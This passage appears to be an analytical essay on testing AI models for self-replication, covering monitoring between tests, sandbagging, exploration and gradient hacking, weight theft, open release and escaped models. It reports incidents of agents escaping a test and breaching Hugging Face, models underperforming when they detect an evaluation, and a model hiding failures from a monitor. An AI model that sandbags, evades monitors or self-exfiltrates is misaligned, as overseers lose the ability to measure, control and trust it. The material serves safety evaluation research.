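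Developers could space the tests by ability instead. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders have proposed that companies prove their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass a set level of capability. They prefer to base the levels on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The skills needed for replication depend heavily on such gains, so developers would have to rely mostly on the other tests.

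More frequent testing also won't reveal behaviour that the test itself can't detect. A one-hour task given every day would still miss problems that begin after three hours. The choice of what to count can also hide a change. During one of the runs behind the July research model, the overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed roughly constant, while serious cases, such as sharing data that an agent was not supposed to share, rose sharply.

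Someone also has to act on the results. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some signs and failed to act on others. On 27 June, for example, staff traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym test, and the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. Anthropic's reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms. Tests with the safeguards off are also risky, as both companies found in July, so a developer needs better containment before running more of them.

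### Monitoring between tests

Both companies have added continuous monitoring, which covers the time between tests. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI requires it for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of that work. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when OpenAI replayed the July attack with the new system, the first alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face.

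The September incident was a less favourable test of the system, because its designers did not have that case to work from. Monitoring flagged the agent within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. The run then failed to stop automatically, and staff took about two and a half hours to stop it by hand. OpenAI abandoned the model, although its training had already penalised the behaviour correctly.

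Monitoring detects only what a model tries to do, so it would miss a model that could copy itself to another server but has had no reason to try. Developers therefore still need to test ability during training, and in those tests there is again a case for fine-tuning, one that doesn't depend on attackers. A finished model may never be trained further, but testers know that a checkpoint will be, probably the same day.

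Suppose a checkpoint succeeds on 30% of replication tasks, the danger threshold is 50%, and the next test is a month away. The tester needs to know whether a month of the developer's own training could add 20 percentage points. They could fine-tune a copy on similar tasks to get a rough forecast, test again sooner, or lower the threshold to leave a margin.

A forecast or a margin works best if abilities grow gradually. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators of future incidents to ask whether the misbehaviour emerged suddenly and whether particular training runs reinforced it. If sudden changes are common, a developer will need to test more often, because a copy fine-tuned today will be a poor guide to next month's model.

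## Whether a model shows its full ability when tested

A low score is reassuring only if the model did its best, no matter how often the developer tests it. Premise 4 is that a test without fine-tuning shows the ability the model would have when acting for itself, which assumes that the model does its best in the test.

A tester who fine-tunes a model in a misuse test is imitating an attacker, but in an autonomy test the model itself may be the adversary and may have a reason to score low. Suppose a developer keeps any model that passes its replication test off the internet. A model trying to escape would do better to fail the test and wait. Nobody fine-tunes the model in this scenario, so premise 1 gives the tester no reason to do so. But the tester still needs to know whether the model failed because it couldn't do the task, and training it to succeed is one of the few ways to find out.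 Fine-tuning is therefore more relevant to autonomy tests than the threat-model argument suggests.

### What each kind of test takes for granted

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, sorts tests of behaviour by how the tester prepares the model, and states the assumption each kind relies on. One of his examples is a test of whether a model can train other models on servers rented from Amazon. A model might be able to do this but be disposed to hide it.

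If the tester just prompts the model, the result is reliable only if the model isn't gaming the test. Nothing penalises a wrong answer, so a model that recognises the test can fail it on purpose. Hubinger thinks recognising a test is easier than disguising one. A cautious model can treat every situation as a test until it sees something no tester could fake. The standard example, from the researcher Paul Christiano, is the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factorised.

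A tester who uses reinforcement learning assumes that the model isn't exploration hacking, which means avoiding successful actions so that training never rewards them. The tester lets the model try the task many times and rewards any attempt that ends with a trained model. If no attempt succeeds, the tester has nothing to reward, and the training doesn't improve the model.

Supervised fine-tuning avoids this problem. The tester trains the model on transcripts of people renting the servers and running the training, then tests it on tasks drawn at random from the same collection. The model no longer chooses what it learns from, so to hide its ability it would have to interfere with its own training, which is called gradient hacking. For instance, it might commit to failing badly if it ever noticed that its goals had changed. Any change to its goals would then worsen its performance, so training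 would tend to preserve them. Hubinger thinks gradient hacking would require such detailed knowledge of how training affects the model that supervised tests should remain reliable until models are well beyond human ability. He makes an exception for models that can record their commitments in a database or edit their own weights.

By this reasoning, the test the six-premise argument recommends is the easiest of the three for a model to defeat. Supervised fine-tuning is the hardest to defeat, but reinforcement learning works without demonstrations and can find shortcuts that no human demonstrator would use. Hubinger suggests combining the two when people can demonstrate only the easier versions of a task. The tester first trains the model on those demonstrations and then uses reinforcement learning on the harder versions, so a model hiding its ability has to guess which versions people can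 demonstrate.

Carlsmith's hypothesis about tasks whose results people can check relies partly on the same guesswork. He is unsure about it, and also gives a weaker version limited to tasks that people can already do themselves. The argument for the stronger version is that the model already has the knowledge, and training pushes it towards anything that uses that knowledge. Carlsmith quotes the researcher Carl Shulman on a communist spy in the Manhattan Project, who could do good work and stay loyal to his cause because nobody was altering his brain each time he happened to help the project.

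The main objection to the stronger version is that a tester has nothing to train on if the model produces only failures and nobody knows what success involves. The model may still avoid sandbagging because it can't be sure what the tester can demonstrate, especially if the tester has other AI systems to ask. Carlsmith accepts that in such a case the model's uncertainty, rather than the training itself, prevents the sandbagging. A model that correctly guessed what the tester could demonstrate could still sandbag successfully.

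Most steps of replication fall under the weaker version, but getting weights past a developer's defences may fall only under the stronger one. A tester can easily see whether a file has arrived on an outside server without knowing how to get it there.

### Models that resist reinforcement learning

A common method of reinforcement learning, called GRPO, shows how a model could block its own training. The model makes a group of attempts at each task, and the trainer compares the reward for each attempt, rᵢ, with the average for the group:

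Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

Training makes attempts with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If one attempt in eight succeeds, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, A is about 2.6 for the success and about −0.4 for each failure. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from that task.

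A model therefore has to fail almost without exception to hide an ability. If it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, a tester who runs 32,000 attempts can expect 32 successes to reward. If it succeeds once in a million, the chance of seeing any success is about 3%. Hiding an ability is easier in replication tests because a single attempt can take hours, which limits how many a tester can run. With only 300 attempts, a model that succeeds once in 1,000 has a 74% chance of never succeeding.

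In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could keep underperforming during reinforcement learning meant to recover its ability. They made versions of Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model, that underperformed on chosen tasks. When they only instructed the model to write poor code for graphics processors, it returned to its normal level within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, but a version they had trained to underperform stayed well below that level for more than 500 steps.

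The consistency of the model's answers mattered most. On multiple-choice biology questions, a version of the model that chose wrong answers improved from 25%, the score for random guessing, to over 50%. Another version, which chose answers by a fixed rule that ignored the question, did not improve. A fixed rule tends to produce the same answer, and so the same reward, for every attempt at a question.

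The most realistic version underperformed only when its input included a line of code that loads Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software. That line cut the model's pass rate on coding tests from about 65% to about 20%, as the model wrote code that ran but contained logical mistakes. Reinforcement learning barely changed this behaviour.

Supervised fine-tuning undid the resistance quickly. Training on good demonstrations from a smaller Qwen model restored the coding score after about 100 steps. In a biology test with a search tool, reinforcement learning had made the model worse on questions marked as part of an evaluation. Ten steps of supervised training on correct transcripts raised its accuracy on those questions from 80% to 98%.

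These models resisted because the researchers had trained them to, and they reasoned about resisting so openly that monitors caught them. The experiment also used only one family of models and one method of reinforcement learning. It is good evidence that a model can defeat this kind of elicitation, but it does not show whether any model would learn to do so by itself.

Jang and colleagues also found that resisting was harder on tasks that gave partial credit, because attempts earned different rewards even when none fully succeeded. Testers can apply this to replication by giving separate credit for opening an account, renting a machine and getting an answer from the copy, instead of scoring only the final result.

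### The auditing games

The 2024 study of password-locked models found that a few demonstrations could bring back hidden skills, but the researchers knew which models were hiding something. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest at the UK AI Security Institute in which one team prepared five models and a second team had to work out which were holding back, and on which tests. Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were honest, but the first team gave some of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to attract suspicion.

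For the first 160 person-hours, the second team could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity, but could not train them. It classified only one model correctly and accused all three honest models of hiding their ability. One of these, Yew, was a small Llama model padded with extra layers that did nothing. The team expected a model that size to perform better and found it suspicious that Yew kept repeating commands that had already failed. A failed replication attempt is similarly hard to interpret, because a weak model and a strong model imitating a weak one can produce similar transcripts.

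The best tools in this phase were probes, small classifiers that check a model's internal activity for signs of deception. They picked out Cedar, but they were also triggered by the double negatives, and the team didn't trust them enough to act on the result. Probes also generalise poorly from one type of deception to another, according to the research overview in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026).

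The team then had another 80 person-hours and could now train the models. For each test it used a single demonstration, a transcript of a Claude model solving one of the tasks. This exposed Cedar, which underperformed on many tests, and always raised its score above the one it reached with its password. But the team got only two of the five models right overall, which is worse than guessing, and it wrongly cleared Oak.

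Oak underperformed on only one test, a set of hacking puzzles that a model solves by running commands. The team ran out of time to set up training on tests that involve tools. When Taylor and colleagues later set up this training, one demonstration raised Oak's score on the puzzles by about 35 percentage points. Training Oak on other tests had not raised that score. Replication tests resemble these puzzles more than they resemble multiple-choice questions, so a tester would need time to prepare demonstrations that use the right tools.

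The team trained the models to stop refusing harmful requests, but neither Cedar nor Oak improved. A model that has stopped refusing may still be failing on purpose, which complicates testing with a helpful-only model. Earlier studies had more success with this kind of training, often using data closer to the tests.

Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train their models on the test tasks to remove any sandbagging, even though they can't reliably detect it. They caution that the full ability of password-locked models may be easier to elicit than that of models that sandbag for their own reasons.

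### Whether a model could defeat supervised training

The remaining assumption is that the model isn't gradient hacking. *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* acknowledges that there is no convincing experimental evidence about this and offers an indirect argument. Researchers have tried to make models difficult to retrain, usually so that nobody can remove their safety features. They control the training data and method, and can practise against simulated attacks. Yet several hundred steps of fine-tuning consistently undo the defence that the post examines. A model defending itself can affect only its own outputs and internal activity, so resisting retraining should be harder for it than for the researchers.

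The argument covers only supervised training of models at about human level, and it would weaken if researchers found better methods. One reader of the post had a different worry, that a model might use an earlier phase of reinforcement learning to acquire a habit with a secret trigger. Supervised training would then not remove the habit unless the examples happened to contain the trigger. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) built a model that kept withholding answers after light elicitation training but stopped after more of it.

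In his analysis for Redwood Research, Clymer is less worried about gradient hacking than about "more boring failures". Good demonstrations are expensive, and a handful may not be enough. The auditing games are encouraging because one demonstration was enough for each test. Clymer also expects "do not sandbag" to be easy for a model to learn, just as it takes few examples to stop a model from refusing. It is harder to rule out that training a model to copy people would lower its score if its own methods are better.

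A model may also sandbag on the test tasks but not on the training tasks. Clymer imagines a developer with ten dangerous tasks, who trains the model on five chosen at random and tests it on the other five. If the model sandbags on only one of the ten, there is a 50% chance that this task is in the test set and so is never trained on. If it sandbags on two, there is a 22% chance (5/10 × 4/9) that both are in the test set. Oak behaved like this model, in that training on other tests did not change its hacking score.

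A model may be able to tell a person's writing from its own. It could then imitate human transcripts perfectly during training but fail again when it writes the whole transcript itself. One remedy is to insert human corrections at irregular points in the model's own transcripts, so that it can't predict whether it or a person will write the next words.

This kind of training may also fail to bring out some abilities. For example, a future model might be able to learn from experience over a month of work, even though nobody had trained it on tasks that long. The tester would have no practical way to train it to show that ability, which it might need to keep a copy of itself running for months.

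### Teaching an ability or revealing one

Fine-tuning can also lead testers to overestimate a model, by teaching it something it couldn't do before. The clearest case in the auditing games was tic-tac-toe. Training on one demonstration raised most of the models, including honest ones, to nearly 100%, because the opponent always played the same way and the models could repeat the winning moves. A replication test that always uses the same cloud company has the same weakness, because a model trained on one successful registration could repeat the steps there but fail with any other company.

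For Oak, the overstatement could be as large as about 22 points. The demonstration raised its score on the hacking puzzles by about 35 points, but the password raised it by only 13. The difference may be new skill, or ability that the password didn't bring out. The team also kept whichever stage of training gave the highest test score, which tends to inflate the result. Honest models improved too, in two cases by 10 points on tests of science and reasoning, so a gain of that size is poor evidence of sandbagging.

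Suppose the 22 points were all new skill, and a model that scored 25% on a replication test made the same gains. It could reach 38% by trying its hardest and 60% after training. If the danger threshold were 50%, the tester would wrongly conclude from the trained score that the model was dangerous when acting on its own.

The amount of training needed to raise a model's score gives some indication of whether the training revealed an existing ability or taught a new one. A model that is holding back only has to drop a simple habit, so its score should jump after a few examples and then level off. A score that climbs steadily over thousands of examples looks more like learning. However, the tic-tac-toe scores also jumped after one example, so this evidence should not be relied on too heavily. Keeping the training light limits how much it teaches, but also makes it easier for a model that is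 determined to underperform to keep doing so.

Using demonstrations written by a weaker model can also help. If the model under test ends up far better than the weaker one, it is unlikely to have copied the extra ability from the demonstrations. Finke and colleagues describe an April 2026 experiment in which Ryd and colleagues trained sandbagging models on a weaker model's transcripts, then used reinforcement learning with the weaker model as the judge, and recovered almost all of the hidden ability.

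Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, avoid training the model at all. As a language model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, h. The researchers compare these lists when the model answers honestly and when it sandbags. The average difference gives a direction, v, which they scale to length 1. During the test, they move the model to its usual honest position along that direction, t\*, and leave everything else in the list alone:

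h becomes h − (h·v)v + t\*v.

In one small Qwen model, the sandbagging position was −28 and the honest one was +68. Accuracy stayed low until the researchers had moved the model about 60% of the way from the sandbagging position to the honest one, then rose sharply. Setting the position to zero, 29% of the way, recovered about a quarter of the lost accuracy, and moving it the whole way recovered nearly all of it.

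Across eleven password-locked models, the method recovered 94% to 101% of the gap between sandbagging and honest scores, about as much as fine-tuning did. The edit is the same for every question, so it cannot teach the model the answers, which is an advantage over fine-tuning for a tester who wants to know what a model can already do. It did not harm honest models, and edits in random directions did not help.

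This method requires examples of the same model answering honestly, which a sandbagging model may not provide. Harmless questions might be enough in some cases, since a direction found on school science questions also brought out hidden knowledge of hazardous subjects. But the direction for models prompted to sandbag was almost unrelated to the one for models trained to sandbag. The method also failed on models whose training scrambles their internal activity each time they process text. Le and colleagues tested it on multiple-choice questions and short programs, so it is unclear how well it would work over the hours of commands in a replication attempt.

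### Whether current models hold back

Current models often recognise tests. In *Propensities Please*, Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026) gave 13 open-weight reasoning models the chance to avoid a threat, such as decommissioning, by misbehaving. The models' written reasoning showed that they recognised the test. No model reliably behaved well just because it might be watched. Most either refused because misbehaving would be dishonest, or misbehaved despite recognising the test.

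The researchers therefore gave Kimi K2.6 instructions that included a reason to hide its ability, followed by ordinary questions about data analysis. Given the questions alone, it never sandbagged. When a note said that high scores would count as a sign of dangerous ability, it sandbagged on 43% of the questions, and in most of the other cases it doubted the note. The researchers then fine-tuned Kimi on invented documents that supported the note, and the rate rose to 96%. Here fine-tuning lowered the model's effort because it taught the model that high scores had consequences. A tester who wants fine-tuning to produce full effort has to reward success or train the model on examples of it.

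Jang and colleagues tested 12 frontier models on virology questions. The models could read files about a training process they were supposedly in, and the fullest set of files also gave them reasons to underperform. Another model judged whether the tested model had deliberately done badly in each run to influence the training. It classified 56 of 240 runs (23.3%) as deliberate underperformance with the fullest files and 43 of 240 (17.9%) with the barest, so removing most of the hints made little difference.

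When the researchers put the information in the prompt instead, such behaviour was rare without strong hints. With the strongest hints, Gemini 3.0 Pro's accuracy fell by as much as 58 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by about 45. Jang and colleagues conclude that these models can reason about resisting training but lack a natural tendency to do it. The 43 runs with the barest files give some reason to be cautious about that conclusion, though the files still described an artificial situation with a pass mark. GPT-6 Astra, one of the more capable models released since, hid most of its deliberate failures from a monitor when OpenAI told it to.

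### Evidence that could replace fine-tuning

Clymer's case for relying on prompts alone depends on evidence that the model is unlikely to be sandbagging. He suggests checking whether the scores follow smooth trends, whether the model can work out how to sandbag, and whether its pattern of successes and failures looks normal.

The results for Astra and for the models Jang and colleagues tested make it hard to argue that today's leading models can't work out how to sandbag. Trends in replication scores are also little help in detecting sandbagging, because honest scores can jump, as they did between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 in Palisade's experiment. If Opus 4.6 had deliberately shown only half that improvement, evaluators could not have told from the trend.

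The pattern of successes is more useful, because many steps of replication are ordinary work. If a model manages servers for customers every day but can't start one in a test, the tester has good reason to be suspicious. Clymer points out that a model that sandbags on only a few tasks stands out, while one that sandbags on many has to keep doing so despite the work of all the engineers trying to improve it. A developer that sells a coding agent constantly trains it on server work, so it would be hard for the model to hide that skill everywhere. For those steps, a good record in ordinary use could replace fine-tuning.

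A model's ordinary work includes nothing like faking an identity check or getting weights past a developer's security. If a model fails at such a task in a test, the tester has no record of similar work to compare the failure with, and would need fine-tuning or some other check on the model's effort.

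## Weight theft and open release

A model that does its best in a test may do better later if someone else gets its weights and trains it. Premise 5 rules this out by assuming that the weights do not reach people who would train the model to act autonomously, but METR rejects that premise in its protocol.

People could get a model's weights by stealing them, downloading them after an open release, or finding a copy the model made of itself. How much fine-tuning a test should include depends on how they got the weights and what they want.

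### A thief who trains an agent for crime

Suppose a criminal group steals a closed model, trains it on transcripts of fraud and server administration, and leaves it to earn money and copy itself. A test for this case should include fine-tuning because the group trains the model before the model acts.

Theft spares the group the cost of the initial training, the most expensive part of the work. RAND's study of how to protect model weights (2024) cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimates that running a stolen model costs less than half a cent for about 750 words. The group can therefore spend nearly all its money on further training and machines. The gpt-oss study's figure of at least $1 million is a reasonable budget for a well-funded gang, but a state could spend far more.

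A thief can also help the model without training it. Every model in RepliBench failed the identity check for opening an account, but a thief could open one in person and hand it over. A test for this case should therefore give the model an account and a first machine. Otherwise, the test could understate the danger even after expensive fine-tuning.

Criminals can already use AI without stealing it, which weakens the motive for theft. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes people misusing its Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026, and says that AI lets attackers work faster and on more targets with fewer resources. A criminal who wants an agent that is hard to stop has more reason to steal a model, because Anthropic can close a customer's account but could not switch off a stolen copy.

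### A thief who loses control

The same group might be arrested while its agent goes on renting servers, or might order the agent to stop and find that some copies keep running. The agent would still have whatever skills the group had taught it, so the tester should assume the same training budget as for deliberate crime. The tasks should instead test whether the agent can pay its own bills and keep copies running after its owner has tried to shut them down.

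A thief who only wanted a free coding assistant might lose control of the stolen model without having trained it. A test without task-specific fine-tuning would suit that case if it reproduced the thief's security, which is probably weaker than the developer's.

It is hard to say how long a runaway agent would last. In its 2024 protocol, METR said it did not know who would have both the skill and the motive to steal a model and set it up this way, how quickly and effectively society would respond, or what hundreds of thousands of roughly human-level agents could do once they were hard to shut down.

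People responding to an attack might not know which model is behind it. The Indian Express' *Hugging Face confirms data breach by AI agent* reports that, after the July attack, Hugging Face could not tell whether the agents were running on a company's hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or on an unrestricted open-weight one. The models turned out to be OpenAI's, and OpenAI could stop them, but no company could have stopped them if a thief had been running them.

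### An open model that someone trains to replicate

After an open release, nobody has to steal the model, and a single person who downloads it could train it for replication. The easiest change is to remove its safeguards. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, a few dozen training examples and a few minutes are enough to undo current fine-tuning methods meant to make a model resist tampering. Filters that run alongside the model are even easier to remove, because the user can switch them off. A tester should therefore assume that even an attacker with few resources will remove refusals and filters.

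In research with EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, the Institute found that removing dangerous material from the training data was more than ten times as effective at resisting malicious fine-tuning as adding defences after training. This approach suits subjects such as biological weapons, which most users don't need help with. It would be much less useful against replication, which depends heavily on server administration, a skill developers want their models to have.

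The UK AI Security Institute calls worst-case tests with malicious fine-tuning "a crucial step" before an open release. The budget for these tests should be large, because a developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. Someone might train the model a year later with better methods, starting from a version that others have improved. For a capable open model, $1 million is closer to a minimum than a maximum.

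Hardware may still limit how far such a model spreads. The US telecommunications agency NTIA notes that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres. Their owners could shut down any copies they discovered. A tester should count this hardware limit as a separate obstacle, because it doesn't reduce what training could teach the model.

Open models can also help defenders. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026) reports that leading closed models refused to help Hugging Face reconstruct the attack, so the company used a Chinese open-weight model. Nvidia and others took this as an argument for open models. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei replied that attackers might sometimes benefit more than defenders, and that rigorous testing before release should settle whether an open model raises the risk.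 A test without fine-tuning could not settle this, because people can train the model once it is released.

### How far open models are behind

Progress in open models also matters to developers who keep their weights secret. According to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026, slightly further behind than in October 2025. The gap averaged 8 points on Epoch's index of general capability, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

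For example, Kimi K2.6, an open model released in April 2026, scores 151.6 in Epoch AI's data. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scores 153.5. The margins of error are wide (148 to 159 for Kimi and 151 to 161 for Gemini), so any estimate of the gap in months is rough.

The gap may be larger for the skills that replication needs. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that open models were six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into nearly eight.

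On any of these estimates, keeping a model's weights secret delays public access to similar ability by less than a year. If a closed model would need only some extra training to replicate itself, people may soon be able to train an open model to do the same. Fine-tuning the closed model in a test would give some warning of this, although models with similar general scores may not gain equally from the same training.

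### A model that escapes and is then improved

If a model copies itself out of its developer's control, nobody will have trained it to do so. A test of whether it can escape should therefore measure its existing ability, and use fine-tuning only to check that the model is performing as well as it can. What it can do after escaping is a separate question, because the people who find it may train it.

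Suppose an employee of a hosting company discovers the copy on a rented server and posts the weights online. The tester should then assume the same large budget as for an openly released model. If the employee keeps the weights and trains the model alone, a much smaller budget would be realistic. As in the earlier worked example, the copy could be below the danger threshold when it escaped but above it after somebody paid for expensive training.

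This case arises only if the model can escape. Anthropic lists self-exfiltration among eight ways a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe, according to *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi (2026) on the company's August 2026 report. Anthropic argues that it would probably detect an escape and limit the harm. The blogger is not convinced, pointing out that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during an evaluation and that the company noticed only when it reviewed its records after OpenAI's incident. That is a fair criticism of Anthropic's ability to detect an escape, but it isn't evidence that the models could have reached their own weights.

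### How likely theft is

RAND interviewed 32 experts and identified 38 ways to steal model weights, including password theft, bribery and armed break-ins. Attackers have already used the vast majority of them, though not necessarily against AI companies. RAND then defined five security levels according to which attackers each should stop.

| Security level | Attackers it should usually stop | Independent layers of security |
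|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Not specified |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups and insiders | 2 |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | 4 |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 8 |

RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, the highest security level, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. The experts disagreed most about the top levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop everybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. In 2026, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* set out a first version of detailed requirements for SL5, so developers at least have a more specific target.

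Outsiders can't easily tell which level a developer has reached. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that AI companies don't state their level publicly and offered only a personal estimate. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) announced stronger protection for the company's model weights with the release of Claude Opus 4, but under Anthropic's own system of levels. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company's 2026 policy requires protection against insiders and names RAND's SL4 in its recommendations to the industry, though that doesn't amount to a claim that Anthropic has reached SL4. Anthropic also redacts parts of its public safety roadmap, partly to avoid telling attackers too much about its current protections. This is sensible, but it means that outsiders have to take premise 5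 largely on trust.

RAND counts at least one known permanent leak of a leading model, and arguably two. It cites the leak of a Meta language model in 2023 and one that the French company Mistral confirmed in 2024. The public record probably understates the problem, because skilled attackers often go unnoticed for years and governments keep secret many of the attacks they discover.

A breach at Anthropic's suppliers shows that people can gain unauthorized access to a model without stealing its weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors used a flaw to get an access key in 2026. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the filters that block dangerous biology requests. Nobody took the weights, so the contractors could have misused the model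 through prompts, but the key did not let them train a copy on their own machines.

Competitors can also copy some of a model's abilities without its weights by training their own model on its answers, which is called distillation. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that American security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of doing this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. Premise 5 would still be true of the original models, but the competitors could train their copy however they liked, and no test of the original would show what the result could do.

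### Whether good security restores the premise

A defender of testing without fine-tuning could reply that a developer with good security has made premise 5 true, and would be partly right. Strong security can rule out most thieves, and some of the same measures make self-exfiltration harder. For instance, SL4 includes hardware that limits how fast data can leave the place where the weights are stored. At one megabyte per second, a thief or the model would need about 23 days to copy a two-terabyte file. RAND's experts disagreed about whether such limits work and whether they would interfere with legitimate use.

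The protection has to last, however. RAND points out that an attack with a low chance of success becomes a serious threat if enough groups try it. If each attempt had a 5% chance and the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of 20 would succeed would be 64% (1 − 0.95^20). A developer doesn't have to guard a model forever, because theft adds less once open models are equally capable, which would take four to eight months on the estimates above. By then, though, anyone could download a model that poses the danger the developer was guarding against.

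Better security also changes which thief the tester should have in mind. If a developer can keep out criminal gangs but not a determined intelligence agency, theft is less likely, but anyone who succeeds will have far more money and expertise than a gang. The tester should therefore assume a larger training budget.

Relying on security to justify a lighter test is also circular. Developers generally decide how much security a model needs by testing how dangerous it is, and METR treats even possessing the weights as a decision that requires a test result, because somebody might steal them. If the tester leaves out fine-tuning because the weights are secure, the developer cannot use the score to decide whether they are secure enough. A developer who relied on a score below the danger threshold would conclude that a theft was tolerable, even if a thief could train the model past that threshold.

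Security can therefore justify leaving fine-tuning out of a test only if the required security level was set without using that test. A developer could do this by assuming the worst about the model and protecting it against the most capable states from the start, but RAND did not think such protection was possible in 2024.

### Whether misuse tests already cover replication

The other reply is that theft turns an autonomy risk into misuse, which the developer's misuse tests should cover because they already allow for fine-tuning. The adversary is indeed the human who trained the model, but the tests would also have to measure the skills that replication needs. The main misuse tests are for biology and cybersecurity, and neither covers all four steps in RepliBench.

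| Step | Biology tests | Cybersecurity tests |
|---|---|---|
| Get money and computing power | No | Only by theft or hacking |
| Get hold of the weights | No | Yes, if security measures protect them |
| Install and run a copy | No | Usually not |
| Keep the copy running | No | Partly, if the model has to avoid detection |

A model can be good at designing proteins but unable to set up a server. METR says its autonomy protocol would miss a model that is dangerous only because of its skill in a narrow scientific field, so developers need separate tests for such skills.

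Cybersecurity tests come closer, but a high score can overstate a model's ability to replicate. In Palisade Research's experiment, Qwen3.6-27B often obtained the weights but failed to produce a working copy. A low score can understate that ability, because a model that can earn money and rent a server may never need to hack anything. This matters most when a thief has already provided the weights and the first machine, since the model can then skip the steps that cybersecurity tests measure best.

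Developers also differ in how much weight they give to these tests. thezvi finds it odd that Anthropic's August 2026 report leaves cyberattacks out of its core threat models, which are autonomy, automated AI research, and biological and chemical weapons. Biology results would give little support to someone relying on misuse tests to draw conclusions about a stolen, self-copying model.

If a developer has already fine-tuned a version of its model for cybersecurity tests, it could run a replication test on that version with little extra work. The score might still be too low, because training on security puzzles does not teach a model to rent machines or keep a server running. To imitate a thief who wants a model to copy itself, the developer would have to add training on those tasks.

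## Models that train themselves or their successors

A model might train itself, without needing a thief to do it. Premise 6 assumes that it cannot raise its own ability this way. If it can, the argument could fail even when there is no human adversary, which is the case where fine-tuning is supposed to be unnecessary.

### Three ways to improve after a test

A model could do training work inside the company that developed it. It could escape and fine-tune its own copy of the weights. Or it could leave its weights unchanged and collect notes, tools and better scaffolding as it works.

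| What it needs | Training work inside the developer | Escaped copy that fine-tunes itself | Notes, tools and scaffolding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Access through the developer's training system | A full copy that it can edit | None |
| Computing power | The developer's | Rented or stolen | Little more than it needs to run |
| Data | The developer's collections | Public data and its own transcripts | Its own experience |
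| A way to score progress | The developer's tests | Tests it finds or builds | Whether its last attempt worked |
| Skill | Enough for part of the job, with people to help | Enough for the whole job | Programming and record-keeping |
| Who could notice | Staff and monitoring systems | Hosting companies, payment firms, owners of hijacked machines | Anyone who reads its files |

Training work at a developer counts as self-training only if nobody directs it. If staff decide to train a successor and a model writes the code, the developer can test the successor before using it. The premise fails if the model starts a training run that nobody ordered or changes the data in one that staff ordered. Changed data would probably be harder to spot than an extra run. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as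 Claude writes more code, so reviewers may have less time for each change.

A developer can at least stop the work, which nobody can do for an escaped copy on unknown machines. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company temporarily shut down its training service on 20 July, after it discovered the attack by its agents. New restrictions in August cut the computing power for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models by a further 59.2% in a week. But other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power, so the restrictions hardly reduced the total amount of training.

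Notes and tools don't change the weights, so they leave premise 6 true. They cast doubt on premise 4, that the test shows the model's full ability. The remedy is a longer test with better scaffolding, and fine-tuning is at best a substitute.

### Leike's case that an escaped model would fall behind

In *Self-exfiltration is a key dangerous capability*, a 2023 post on his blog *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, Jan Leike predicted that an escaped model's abilities would most likely become "stale" and that it would lose influence relative to newer models. To keep up, it would need a great many GPUs (the graphics processors that run and train models) and world-class machine learning skill. If a model had that skill, its developer could already be using it to build better models, with far more computing power.

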